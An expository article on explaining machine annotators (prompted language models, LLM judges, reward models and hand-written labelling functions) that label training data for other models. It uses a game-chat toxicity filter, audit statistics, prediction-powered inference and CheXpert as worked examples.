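# Explaining AI systems that label training data for other AI systems

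## What machine annotators do and what it means to explain one

Most machine-learning models that sort messages, answer questions or rank texts learn from labeled examples. A label might mark a message as "abusive" or "harmless", or record which of two answers is better. People long supplied these labels, but software now supplies a growing share. A *machine annotator* is a program or model whose labels, preferences or scores developers use to train another model, called the *student*. Explaining a machine annotator means finding out why it gave the outputs it did. This is useful to developers because the student can learn any error the annotator makes regularly.

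Developers first collect raw data, such as chat messages, questions, or pairs of answers to the same question. The annotator then attaches an output to each item. Developers usually clean the result by removing duplicates and doubtful cases, then train the student until its outputs match the labels or earn high scores. They generally deploy only the student.

### The game-chat example

Suppose a game studio wants a filter that catches abusive messages in live chat. It has 100,000 old messages and no labels. For each message, the studio sends a large language model a prompt with a definition of toxicity, the message, and the ten seconds of chat before it. The model returns "toxic" or "not toxic". The studio then trains a small filter on the labelled messages. The filter runs on every line that players type and receives only that line, without the earlier chat.

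Real projects come close to this invented case. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) describes a similar annotator for gaming streams, in which Microsoft's language model Phi-4 receives each message with the preceding ten seconds of chat, because the meaning of a remark often depends on what came before. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025), in *Unified Game Moderation*, describe the later stages at the games company Ubisoft. They ran GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, over 15 public datasets that people had already labelled for toxicity. They kept only the entries on which the model and the people agreed, and used those to extend a small chat filter to new languages. The studio trains a filter, rather than sending live chat to the large model, for the same reason they do, which is that a small model is fast and avoids the continuous cost of the large one. They report that in production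 their filter identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour warrants a sanction.

### Kinds of annotator and what each one outputs

The simplest machine annotators are hand-written rules. *Data Programming* (2016) calls them labelling functions. Each is a short program that labels part of the data and makes some mistakes, and different functions may contradict one another. For game chat, one rule might mark any message containing a word from a list of slurs as harmful, while another marks "gg" (good game) as harmless. A statistical model then estimates how accurate each rule is and combines their outputs into one label per message. People can find out why a rule fired by reading it.

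A trained classifier is a model that has learned from an earlier set of labels. It usually outputs a probability, such as 0.92 for "toxic", and the developer chooses the threshold above which the label is applied. The classifier computes the probability using numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it was 0.92 just by reading them.

Prompted language models need no training for the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a description of the task, the written guideline that human experts had followed, and the item to label, and the model returned a label. Some developers also collect a *rationale*, the reason an annotator states for its label. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, treats the label and rationale as the output of a function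 with four inputs: the text, the set of allowed labels, the level of detail in the instructions, and a line that assigns the annotator an identity such as "Female". Any of the four can affect the label. If the label changes from "Harassment" to "Not Hateful" when only the identity line changes, that line is one of the label's causes, even if the rationale doesn't mention it.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade a text or to choose between texts. When it chooses, its output is a preference rather than a label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to pick the better of two answers. Because such judges can favour an answer for its position, the study ran each comparison 32 times with the answers in random order and kept the majority choice. Other judges apply a rubric, a written list of criteria.

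A *reward model* gives a single answer a numerical score, which training then tries to raise. The usual construction, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is a's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

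$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a wins about 73 comparisons out of 100. With a difference of 3.0, the probability would be about 0.95. Developers fit the scores to recorded preferences by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Here, that loss is about 0.31 if a was preferred and about 1.31 if b was, so a preference that contradicts the current scores adds more to the loss.

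The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and an explanation of a reward model has to show why one answer scored higher than another.

Finally, teachers write whole answers for the student to imitate, a practice called distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time or, in a finer version, to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Lambert estimates that Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, contained about 10 million training tokens and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, about 10 billion. The facts, length, tone and layout of a teacher's output all act as annotation, with no separate label, so an explanation has to specify which of them it is about.

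### From weak supervision to AI feedback

Weak supervision is training on cheap, imperfect labels from rules and similar sources. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned it into a working system in *Snorkel*. In their user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing labelling functions than by labelling data by hand, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than after seven hours of hand labelling. But people still wrote every rule, so the annotator contained only what its makers had put there.

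That changed when language models became good enough to do the judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. They used about ten written principles, while earlier methods had needed tens of thousands of human labels. A language model received a prompt, two candidate responses and a principle, and picked the better response. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used its scores to train the assistant. They warned that this automates decision-making further and "quite possibly" obscures it. As part of their remedy, they had the judging model write out its reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning produced the choice.

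In the edition of his book current as of September 2026, Lambert calls AI feedback a default method, with too many examples to list easily. He reports that machine-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as training text, but that the leading laboratories still value human preference data highly. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, also finds that more and more models are trained on the output of other models, and lists the passing of biases from one model to the next among the risks.

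Price accounts for much of this. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on one earlier project's payments to crowdworkers. Their machine-made examples cost one to two cents each, including both the text and the label. Machine labels are not always checked carefully, at least in social-science research, where they are used for statistical analysis rather than to train other models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on this use of language models. Many recommended it without rigorous validation, and only 8 argued against it.

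Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, whereas machine preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Results from Banerjee and colleagues fit the claim that machine data has little noise. Their judge voted 32 times on each pair of helpfulness answers, and on average 91.9% of its votes on a pair agreed with the majority. They add that this consistency does not show that the judge reflects human preferences.

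In the game-chat case, suppose the annotator marks every message with the word "trash" as toxic. It labels "you are trash" correctly but also marks "that gun is trash" as toxic, which is wrong. This is a *systematic error* because the wrong labels follow a pattern in the input, which the student can learn. The same number of random errors would add noise to the training data without teaching the student any particular mistake. A label counts as wrong if it differs from the *gold label*, which trusted people have assigned.

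### What counts as an explanation

A *local explanation* accounts for one label. For example, the annotator labeled "That gun is trash" as toxic because it contains "trash", and would have labeled it as not toxic if the word had been "weak". A *global explanation* states the rule that an annotator follows across many inputs, for instance that it marks a message as toxic if the message contains a slur, a threat or the word "trash". Many local explanations may suggest a global one, but they can also mislead, because the messages that people choose to examine are rarely a representative sample of the 100,000.

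An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually caused the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. For the message "that gun is trash", the annotator might give the rationale "the message demeans another player", which sounds like a reason a moderator would give. If the word "trash" alone decides the label, that rationale is unfaithful, and the faithful explanation is that the message contains the word. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that the reasons given by both human and machine annotators are unreliable, because they often fail to reflect how the decision was made.

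*Fidelity* is easier to measure. It is the share of cases in which an explanation, used as a rule, predicts the annotator's output. If the three-part rule above reproduces 940 of the annotator's 1,000 labels, its fidelity is 94%. Predicting the annotator's mistakes also raises fidelity, because the comparison is with the annotator's labels rather than gold labels.

An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. If the annotator marks 5% of messages as toxic, the rule "nothing is toxic" has 95% fidelity but explains nothing. A rule about capital letters might also score well because angry players type in capitals, even if the annotator's labels do not depend on capitals. Oesterling and colleagues therefore tested the readable models they fitted to annotators' labels in two ways. The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with more than 80% accuracy, which measures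 fidelity. They also predicted how the labels would change when the text changed, which is closer to testing what causes the labels.

### Who asks, and about what

The developer at the studio wants a global explanation, preferably before paying for the full run. If one word is causing the trouble, adding a sentence to the prompt may fix thousands of labels. A label reviewer, who checks individual messages and can overturn the annotator, needs a local explanation short enough to use in the few seconds available for each message. A persuasive but false explanation leaves the reviewer worse off than no explanation.

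An auditor might instead worry that the annotator marks one dialect as toxic more often than another. She needs a global account with evidence she can check without trusting the studio, and often she cannot get it. Hohensinner and colleagues note that outsiders who can access only the finished model, and not its training sources, face a transparency gap, because a model's parameters do not by default link back to the data behind them.

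The player who typed "that gun is trash" and found the message blocked is asking about the filter, which is the student. An explanation of the annotator does not fully answer that question.

Explaining an annotator accounts for the labels it produces, but not for everything a student model learns from them. The developer may change the data before training. At Ubisoft, Yang and colleagues discarded every entry on which GPT-4o-mini and the human labellers disagreed, so the filter never learned from those entries. Training can also affect students differently. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on growing amounts of data from the same generator and judge. On the helpfulness task, the quality of two models levelled off, while the third, Olmo-3-7B, got worse at the largest data budget. They averaged only two runs per setting, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but explaining the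 judge alone would not show why only one student declined.

A student may also learn only part of the annotator's rule, or something else altogether, sometimes including traits of the teacher that no reader would find in the data. The studio's filter must differ from its annotator in at least one way, because it never receives the earlier chat. Suppose the annotator marked "nice one" as toxic because a teammate had made a serious mistake four seconds earlier. That explanation can be entirely faithful to the annotator, but it can't explain why the filter blocks the same words. The filter may have learned that "nice one" is an insult.

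## What an accuracy check settles and what it leaves open

The easiest way to check a machine annotator is to audit it by having trusted people label a random sample of the same items. The share of labels that match is the annotator's accuracy. An audit doesn't require access to the annotator's workings or a theory of how it decides. A developer who can get what she needs from an audit has no reason to seek an explanation as well. Whether an audit is enough depends mostly on what she plans to do with the labels.

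### Two annotators that are each 92% accurate

Suppose the game studio tries two annotators on its 100,000 chat messages, of which 22,000 are truly toxic, and each annotator gets 8,000 labels wrong. The noisy annotator flips 8,000 labels at random. The biased annotator makes all its mistakes on messages written in a particular dialect. Players wrote 10,000 messages in that dialect, and 1,000 of those are toxic. The biased annotator labels these 1,000 correctly, but it also marks 8,000 of the 9,000 harmless dialect messages as toxic.

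An audit of 1,000 random messages should find about 80 errors in either case. Chance in sampling can alone move that count between roughly 63 and 97, so the total doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The filters trained on the two sets of labels will differ a great deal. Take any kind of message of which a share q is truly toxic. The noisy annotator marks this share of them as toxic:

$$0.92q + 0.08(1-q) = 0.08 + 0.84q.$$

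The result is above one half exactly when q is above one half, so the best guess for each kind of message is the same as it would be with perfect labels. The filter needs more data to learn these guesses, and a filter large enough to memorise individual messages may reproduce some of the flips, but the labels contain no false rule for it to learn. The biased annotator, by contrast, marks 9,000 of the 10,000 dialect messages as toxic. If nothing in the text distinguishes the 1,000 it did not mark, the filter matches its training labels best by blocking every dialect message. It then blocks all 9,000 harmless dialect messages, 1,000 more than the annotator mislabelled.

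The audit does hold the evidence for this, as the expected counts show:

| | Noisy annotator | Biased annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 audited messages | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms and misses | 62 and 18 | 80 and 0 |
| Errors among about 100 dialect messages | 8 | 80 |
| Errors among about 900 other messages | 72 | 0 |
| Share of all messages marked toxic | 26.5% | 30% |

Sorting the errors by dialect reveals the rule immediately, but someone has to think of doing that, and the audit sheet may not have a column for dialect.

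### How accurate annotators are, and how they err

Accuracy varies so much between tasks that a general figure is of little use. Tseng and colleagues gave language models 1,000 items that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled. Four models without built-in reasoning averaged between 64% and 69%, but individual results ran from 43% on one legal dataset to 86.5% on another. Asking the models to think step by step lowered all four averages slightly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the accuracy levels are out of date, but accuracy probably still varies widely between tasks.

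More recent models still have high error rates on some tasks. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 family and several open models on tweets by US legislators, which people had labelled as civil or uncivil. The best language-model set-up, GPT-5.5-mini with a few worked examples in its prompt, mislabelled 16% of the civil tweets and 47% of the uncivil ones. Different models also tended to mislabel the same tweets. When two language models were compared, both mislabelled an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong, whereas unrelated errors would have given about 13%. Some of those tweets may be hard for anyone to judge, but a student model can learn mistakes that are concentrated in the same texts.

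A summary figure can be exactly right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models on tweets, 43% of which were hateful. One model, Zephyr, marked exactly 43.0% as hateful, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. These errors canceled out in the total, though about 27% of all its labels were wrong. Another model, Mistral, flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets. The models have only 7 billion parameters each, so the study is weak evidence of how often current annotators fail in this way. It does show why an audit should count false alarms and misses separately.

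### When the annotator changes the conclusion

Researchers often use machine labels to compare groups, and for this purpose the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. In the chat example, 10% of the dialect messages are truly toxic, against 23.3% of the others. The noisy annotator's labels give 16.4% and 27.6%, so the gap shrinks but the dialect messages still have the lower rate. The biased annotator's labels give 90% and 23.3%, and the studio concludes that speakers of this dialect are by far its most abusive players when they are less abusive than the rest.

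*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a regression on machine labels is unbiased only if the errors average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables, or E[e | X] = 0, where e is the machine label minus the true one. Errors do harm when they vary with the thing under study, so systematic error is not always worse than noise. In a simulation in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), adding one point to every score left the estimated slope at 0.49, close to the true 0.50, while random error in the scores cut it to 0.29.

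Such errors seem to be common. *Large Language Model Hacking* takes its name from the way a choice of model or prompt can produce a false finding, on purpose or by accident. The study collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more frequent in one group of texts than in another. It ran every test once with human labels and once with machine labels, then compared the results. With GPT-4o, the machine labels produced a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, the machine labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of case gives GPT-4o a risk of about 31%, the lowest in the study. The smallest models reached 50%.

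These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the study counts a verdict as wrong whenever the two tests fall on different sides of the significance threshold, and results close to the threshold flip easily. False positives approached 70% near the threshold. But wrong conclusions were still frequent well away from it, and for several models and tasks the labeling errors did more damage than random errors would have at the same F1 score (a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases that the annotator catches). On one task, labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

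By picking among the models and prompts tested, a researcher who wanted a particular answer could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences.

Comparing several annotators does not protect against a bias they share. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used their labelled tweets to test whether Republican legislators were more uncivil than Democrats. The human labels gave a small negative coefficient for Republicans. All ten language-model set-ups gave a positive one, and eight were statistically significant. An older, much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human labels came close to the human result. But on a dataset of news articles about political threats, GPT-5.5 tracked the human benchmark best. A researcher could not have known in advance, from the models themselves, which to trust on which task.

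### The case for checking without explaining

None of this yet shows that anyone needs an explanation, because human labels exposed the problem in every one of these studies and can also correct the estimate. An audit measures whether the labels are right, which is what matters. An explanation may be false, and even if it is true ("it relies on the word 'trash'"), somebody still has to compare the rule's results with gold labels to find out whether the rule does any harm. If the supplier replaces the model, a developer can repeat the audit the next day, but an explanation of the old model may no longer apply.

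The repair is simple for an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the annotator's own average and adjust it by the average error found in the audit:

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{annotator's share} + \text{mean of (gold label} - \text{machine label)}.$$

Toxic is coded as 1 and harmless as 0. The biased annotator marks 30% of all messages as toxic. In an audit of 1,000 messages, each of the 80 false alarms has an error of 0 − 1 = −1 and every other message has an error of 0, so the mean error is −0.08. The corrected share is therefore 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, or 22%, which is the true figure. This correction doesn't require knowing that dialect was involved.

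The machine labels also make the estimate more precise, because the uncertainty then comes mainly from their errors, which vary less than the labels do. With 1,000 gold labels alone, the 95% confidence interval around 22% is about ±2.6 percentage points. Adding the machine labels and the correction narrows it to about ±1.7 points, which would otherwise take some 2,270 gold labels.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the idea to regressions under the name design-based supervised learning. They show the need for it with a simulation in which the machine labels are 90% accurate, yet the regression's 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each machine label with a corrected number:

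$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - g_i).$$

Here g is a prediction of the gold label y, R is 1 if experts labelled the item and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the item entered the expert sample. In the full method, a separate model predicts g from the machine label and other variables, but this example uses the annotator's own label as g. The studio audits 1,000 of 100,000 messages, so π is 0.01. A message outside the audit keeps its machine label. An audited false alarm becomes 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. The 80 audited false alarms lower the total from 30,000 to 22,000, which again gives 22%. All 80 are in the dialect, so they also lower its share from 90% to 10%, which corrects the comparison between groups.

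The guarantee holds however biased the annotator is, but the experts must label a random sample drawn with known probabilities, so they can't use messages that a moderator picked because they looked odd. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must also be independent of the data used for the estimate, so the studio can't tune its prompt on the same 1,000 messages it uses for the correction.

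Correcting for label errors can also make an estimate less precise. In the dialect alone, the correction rests on about 100 audited messages and gives 10% plus or minus about 8 points. Those 100 gold labels by themselves would give plus or minus 6, so using machine labels this bad makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) describes the same weakness in the original method and offers a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found the problem in practice. Design-based supervised learning brought all ten wrong coefficients to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark. But when experts had labelled 10% of the tweets, the corrected interval was 0.30 wide with the best language-model set-up and 0.46 with the worst, compared with 0.25 for the expert labels alone. Combining three models only brought the width back to about 0.25, so the machine labels added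 almost nothing on that task.

*Large Language Model Hacking* likewise found that correction brought false positives down to the normal level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5–10% of a collection, which would be 5,000 to 10,000 of the studio's messages.

Even so, an audit and a correction are enough for a studio that only wants to report how toxic last month's chat was. An explanation of the labels would not improve that figure.

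### What the correction leaves in the training data

But the studio wants a filter, and the filter learns from individual labels. After the correction, the studio knows that 22% of its messages are toxic, but its training file still marks 7,920 harmless dialect messages as toxic, because the auditors found only 80 of the 8,000. The corrected numbers can't replace the labels, because a value of −99 is useful in a sum over thousands of messages but doesn't show whether the message it is attached to is toxic. Egami and colleagues say that their method does not serve tasks that require a label for each document.

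The boundary is not quite absolute, because fitting a logistic regression is a simple form of training and the correction covers it. A student model with a handful of coefficients could therefore learn from corrected data and keep the guarantee. But a neural filter with millions of weights can pick up far more local patterns than 1,000 audited messages can correct, and the proofs by Angelopoulos and colleagues cover a class of estimation problems that doesn't include such networks.

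To repair the training file, the studio has to know which labels to distrust. If it knows that the errors are in the dialect messages, it can have people relabel those 10,000 messages, or drop them, and leave the other 90,000 alone. A description of where the annotator goes wrong is already a partial global explanation of it. The noisy annotator's errors can't be narrowed down to one group of messages in this way, but with enough data its labels can be used without repair.

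### Tested accuracy or a readable model

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over a more general form of this question. One camp holds that tested reliability is enough. They point out that doctors prescribe drugs that did well in trials before anyone understands how they work, and that requiring explanations can lead people to choose a system that explains itself well over one that is more often right. They argue that people who want explanations because they worry about error or unfairness should test for those directly.

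The other camp replies that a test covers only the cases in it, and that for serious decisions people should be able to read the model itself. They consider adding an explanation to an opaque model a poor compromise, because the explanation is simpler than the model and so must be wrong about some cases, and nobody knows which. The disagreement is largely about facts, namely how closely the test cases resemble later use and how much less accurate a readable model would be at the task.

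The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while an audit of a machine annotator measures the quality of the labels used to train the filter. A filter trained on a biased annotator's labels can do worse than the labels themselves. The proper equivalent of a drug trial is to test the finished filter against gold labels from live chat. The case for validation is strongest for this kind of test, and any developer who can afford it should run it. It would show that the filter blocks too many harmless messages, but not that those messages share a dialect, unless somebody had sorted them by dialect. It also comes after the studio has paid for the labels and the training.

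### Where an explanation earns its cost

Explanations help most where gold labels are scarce or in dispute. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 messages were in the dialect, an audit of 1,000 messages would include about ten of them, and an annotator that got eight of those ten wrong could still be more than 99% accurate overall. Gold labels also contain mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets that found at least 3.3% of the labels wrong on average. Some messages may also have no agreed answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* dropped every item on which its human annotators disagreed, so its error rates describe the clearer cases. When moderators can't agree whether friendly insults between teammates are toxic, an accuracy figure for those messages means little, but the moderators can still look at the rule "marks any insult as toxic, even between friends" and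 decide whether they want it.

Any audit describes only the messages it sampled, so its results may not hold when the inputs change. Suppose the game launches in a new region and the dialect grows from 10% of chat to 30%. The noisy annotator stays 92% accurate, but the biased annotator falls to 76% because it still gets 80% of dialect messages wrong. A correction of −8 points is then too small, because the true error is −24 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues can adjust for certain kinds of shift, but Egami and colleagues exclude cases where the new texts are not available when the experts label. A developer who knows about the dialect rule can predict the drop in accuracy before launch.

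The hardest case is when nobody knows which group to check. The studio could sort its 80 errors by game, hour, message length, language, player age and many other properties. If it tests 20 properties unrelated to the errors at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect one to look suspicious by chance. The annotator's stated confidence is a poor guide to where the errors are, and a second annotator may fail on the same messages. All five language-model set-ups that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared failed on the same 10.3% of the tweets. An explanation can help narrow the search. If it suggests that certain dialect words push the annotator towards "toxic", the studio can pull 100 harmless-looking messages that contain them and have people label those. If the annotator were the biased one, an afternoon of this work would show that it had mislabelled nearly nine in ten of the truly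 harmless messages.

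## Choosing an annotator whose rules can be read

A developer can choose an annotator whose rules were written by people and can therefore be read. If the studio had done this, it would not have to search for a hidden dialect rule. Readable annotators have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy, lower coverage (the share of items that get a label) or more labour, and some are less readable than they look.

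### Short programs that vote or abstain

A labelling function looks at one item and either votes for a label or abstains. Ratner and colleagues give an example from a project that searched medical abstracts for chemicals that cause diseases. The function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the names of a chemical and a disease. If it does, the function votes "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. Anyone who can read a little Python can tell exactly why the function voted as it did.

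Ratner and colleagues used between 11 and 33 labeling functions for each of their text projects. Snorkel estimates the accuracy of each one without gold labels. This works because accurate functions agree more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as their mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose the studio writes three functions that each vote "toxic" or "harmless" on every message. The first looks for slurs, the second for an insult next to a player's name, and the third for capital letters. The studio doesn't know how accurate the functions are. It can measure only how often they agree, which is 74% of messages for the first and second, 58% for the first and third, and 56% for the second and third.

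Write a for a function's accuracy and let m = 2a − 1, so that m is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect function. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

$$\text{agreement}_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2 \times \text{agreement}_{12} - 1 = m_1 m_2.$$

The three agreement rates therefore give m₁m₂ = 0.48, m₁m₃ = 0.16 and m₂m₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives m₁² = 0.64, so m₁ is 0.8 and the slur function is 90% accurate. The other two functions are 80% and 60% accurate. An m₁ of −0.8 would fit the counts equally well, so we have to assume that the functions are better than guessing. Snorkel uses the same information to fit a fuller model that also handles abstentions, by searching for the accuracies that make the observed votes most likely.

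If the slur function marks a message as toxic and the other two mark it as harmless, a majority vote would label it harmless. But the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if the message is toxic and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if it is harmless. When both labels are equally common, the message therefore has a 0.072 / 0.120, or 60%, probability of being toxic, and the student trains on that probability. If only 22% of messages are toxic, as in the studio's chat, the same votes give about 30%. A developer can trace either figure back to the votes, the functions' accuracies and the assumed share of toxic messages.

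The estimated accuracies can be badly wrong when functions make the same mistakes. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five functions are no better than a coin toss but always vote alike, and five others are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the five identical functions at 100% and that of the five good ones at 50%. Users often wrote near-duplicates without noticing, so Snorkel searches for pairs of functions that are statistically dependent. A small audit against gold labels would catch the extreme case.

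Coverage is often the larger problem. In a project with the US Food and Drug Administration to find chemical reactions in abstracts, 78.6% of the relations that the combined functions marked as true were correct, but they found only 21.6% of the true ones. A neural network trained on their labels found 39.2%, and a larger share of the relations it marked as true were correct. In the search for chemicals that cause diseases, none of the 33 functions labelled the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", yet the trained network correctly identified the link. Finding links that the functions miss is a large part of why the method works, but reading the functions doesn't explain how the network finds them.

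Results vary with the person writing the labelling functions. In the Snorkel user study, 14 biomedical researchers wrote functions for the same task after the same day of teaching, and the resulting models had F1 scores from 12.0 to 48.7.

### Programs that a language model writes

A language model can write the labelling programs. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for ten programs per dataset instead of one label per item. They combined the programs' votes with Snorkel and trained a small network on the result. This is much cheaper because the number of calls to the model no longer depends on the number of items. For 7,569 medical documents, they put the cost of direct labelling with GPT-4 at over $1,200 and the cost of ten programs at $0.70. The programs can also replace a lot of human work. On a dataset of text-message spam, ten generated programs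 covered every message, compared with 41% for 73 functions written by people. The networks trained on the two sets of labels performed equally well.

Students trained on the programs' labels were more accurate than students trained on GPT-3.5's direct labels on five of eight datasets. The reported average gain of 12.9% covers only those five, and the average over all eight is about 2.7%. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 96.8% on documents about three kinds of cancer, where each class has its own vocabulary. It fell from 84.5% to 57.5% on Yelp reviews and from 73.7% to 66.2% on film reviews, probably because a reviewer's verdict depends on how the words combine. That can't fully explain the drops, since accuracy rose on French book reviews. Accuracy also depends on which model writes the programs. With programs from GPT-4, it was 82% on Yelp reviews.

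When an annotator is a program, people can read its code and find a bad rule before it labels any data. GPT-4o, when asked for a program to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, wrote one that counted green and blue pixels. A person reading the code can see that it classifies the background rather than the bird. Programs that Claude 3 wrote for the same kind of request were right on 78.1% of photographs overall but on only 2.2% in the worst group. An audit that reported only the average would have missed that failure.

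Later work applies the idea to preferences. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs that score an answer for qualities such as logical coherence, and kept fewer than 20 per dataset. Across five datasets, these programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The researchers then trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled either by the programs, which cost about $7, or by GPT-4, which cost about $300 to $360. On RewardBench, a separate test of picking the better of two answers, the program-trained models scored 55.8% and 61.6%, and the GPT-4-trained models scored 52.2% and 57.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so all of these models were weak, and the program-trained ones had only a small advantage. On test items from the original datasets, the program-trained models scored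 five to seven points lower than the GPT-4-trained ones.

Programs can also decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. With most of the small judges in the study, accuracy was highest when the programs passed along between 32% and 42% of the pairs. A developer who does this can read the rules behind the easier labels, which make up roughly 60% of the total.

Huang, Qiu and Sala argue that a bias in such a program is a bug that developers can patch, but their evidence only partly supports this. They added rich formatting to one of two equally good answers and counted how often the programs' verdicts changed. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 23.1% to 13.7%. But the share of pairs in which the formatted answer won rose slightly, from 48.9% to 53.3%.

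*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three short programs for each search query to grade each document's relevance. On collections of short passages, the programs mostly agreed with trained human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it judged the documents directly. On research papers about COVID-19, the programs' agreement was much lower than Sonnet's, at 0.51 against 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding 16 human labels per query to the prompt narrowed that gap to about 0.05 and put the programs ahead of Sonnet on most of the passage collections.

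Many of the remaining errors have an obvious cause in the code. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One relevant passage explained that heat and cold travel across a bridge in the wall but used none of those phrases, so it got the lowest grade. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of using errors like this to correct the programs, but none improved agreement on new passages.

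The study also did not measure whether people can read and check the programs. The median program has about 70 lines, so a developer with three programs for each of 100 queries would have about 21,000 lines to read. Readable rules can also help people who want to get around them. The study did not test this risk, but the studio should expect players who learn what is on its word list to try to get around it.

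### Chest X-rays labelled from their reports

The best-known large-scale use of readable rules is in medical imaging. Hospitals store X-ray images with radiologists' reports on them. Researchers used rules to turn the reports into labels, then trained models on the labeled images. As with the studio's filter, the student never receives the text that the annotator used.

*CheXpert* (2019) presents 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, labelled for 14 observations. According to *CheXbert* (2020), the CheXpert labeller first searches a radiologist's report for words from a hand-made list for each condition. It then applies rules to the grammar of the sentence to decide whether the radiologist asserted the condition, denied it or was unsure. For example, the phrase "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" produces a negative label for an enlarged outline of the heart and the tissue around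 it. If the report doesn't mention a condition, the labeller leaves the entry blank (*VisualCheXbert*, 2021).

A developer who reads the rule about blanks can foresee some wrong labels before looking at any image. Radiologists do not list every condition they looked for, and they may leave out one that is present but irrelevant to the doctor's question. If the developer turns every blank into "negative", she will train the student on some images that show a condition but are labeled negative for it.

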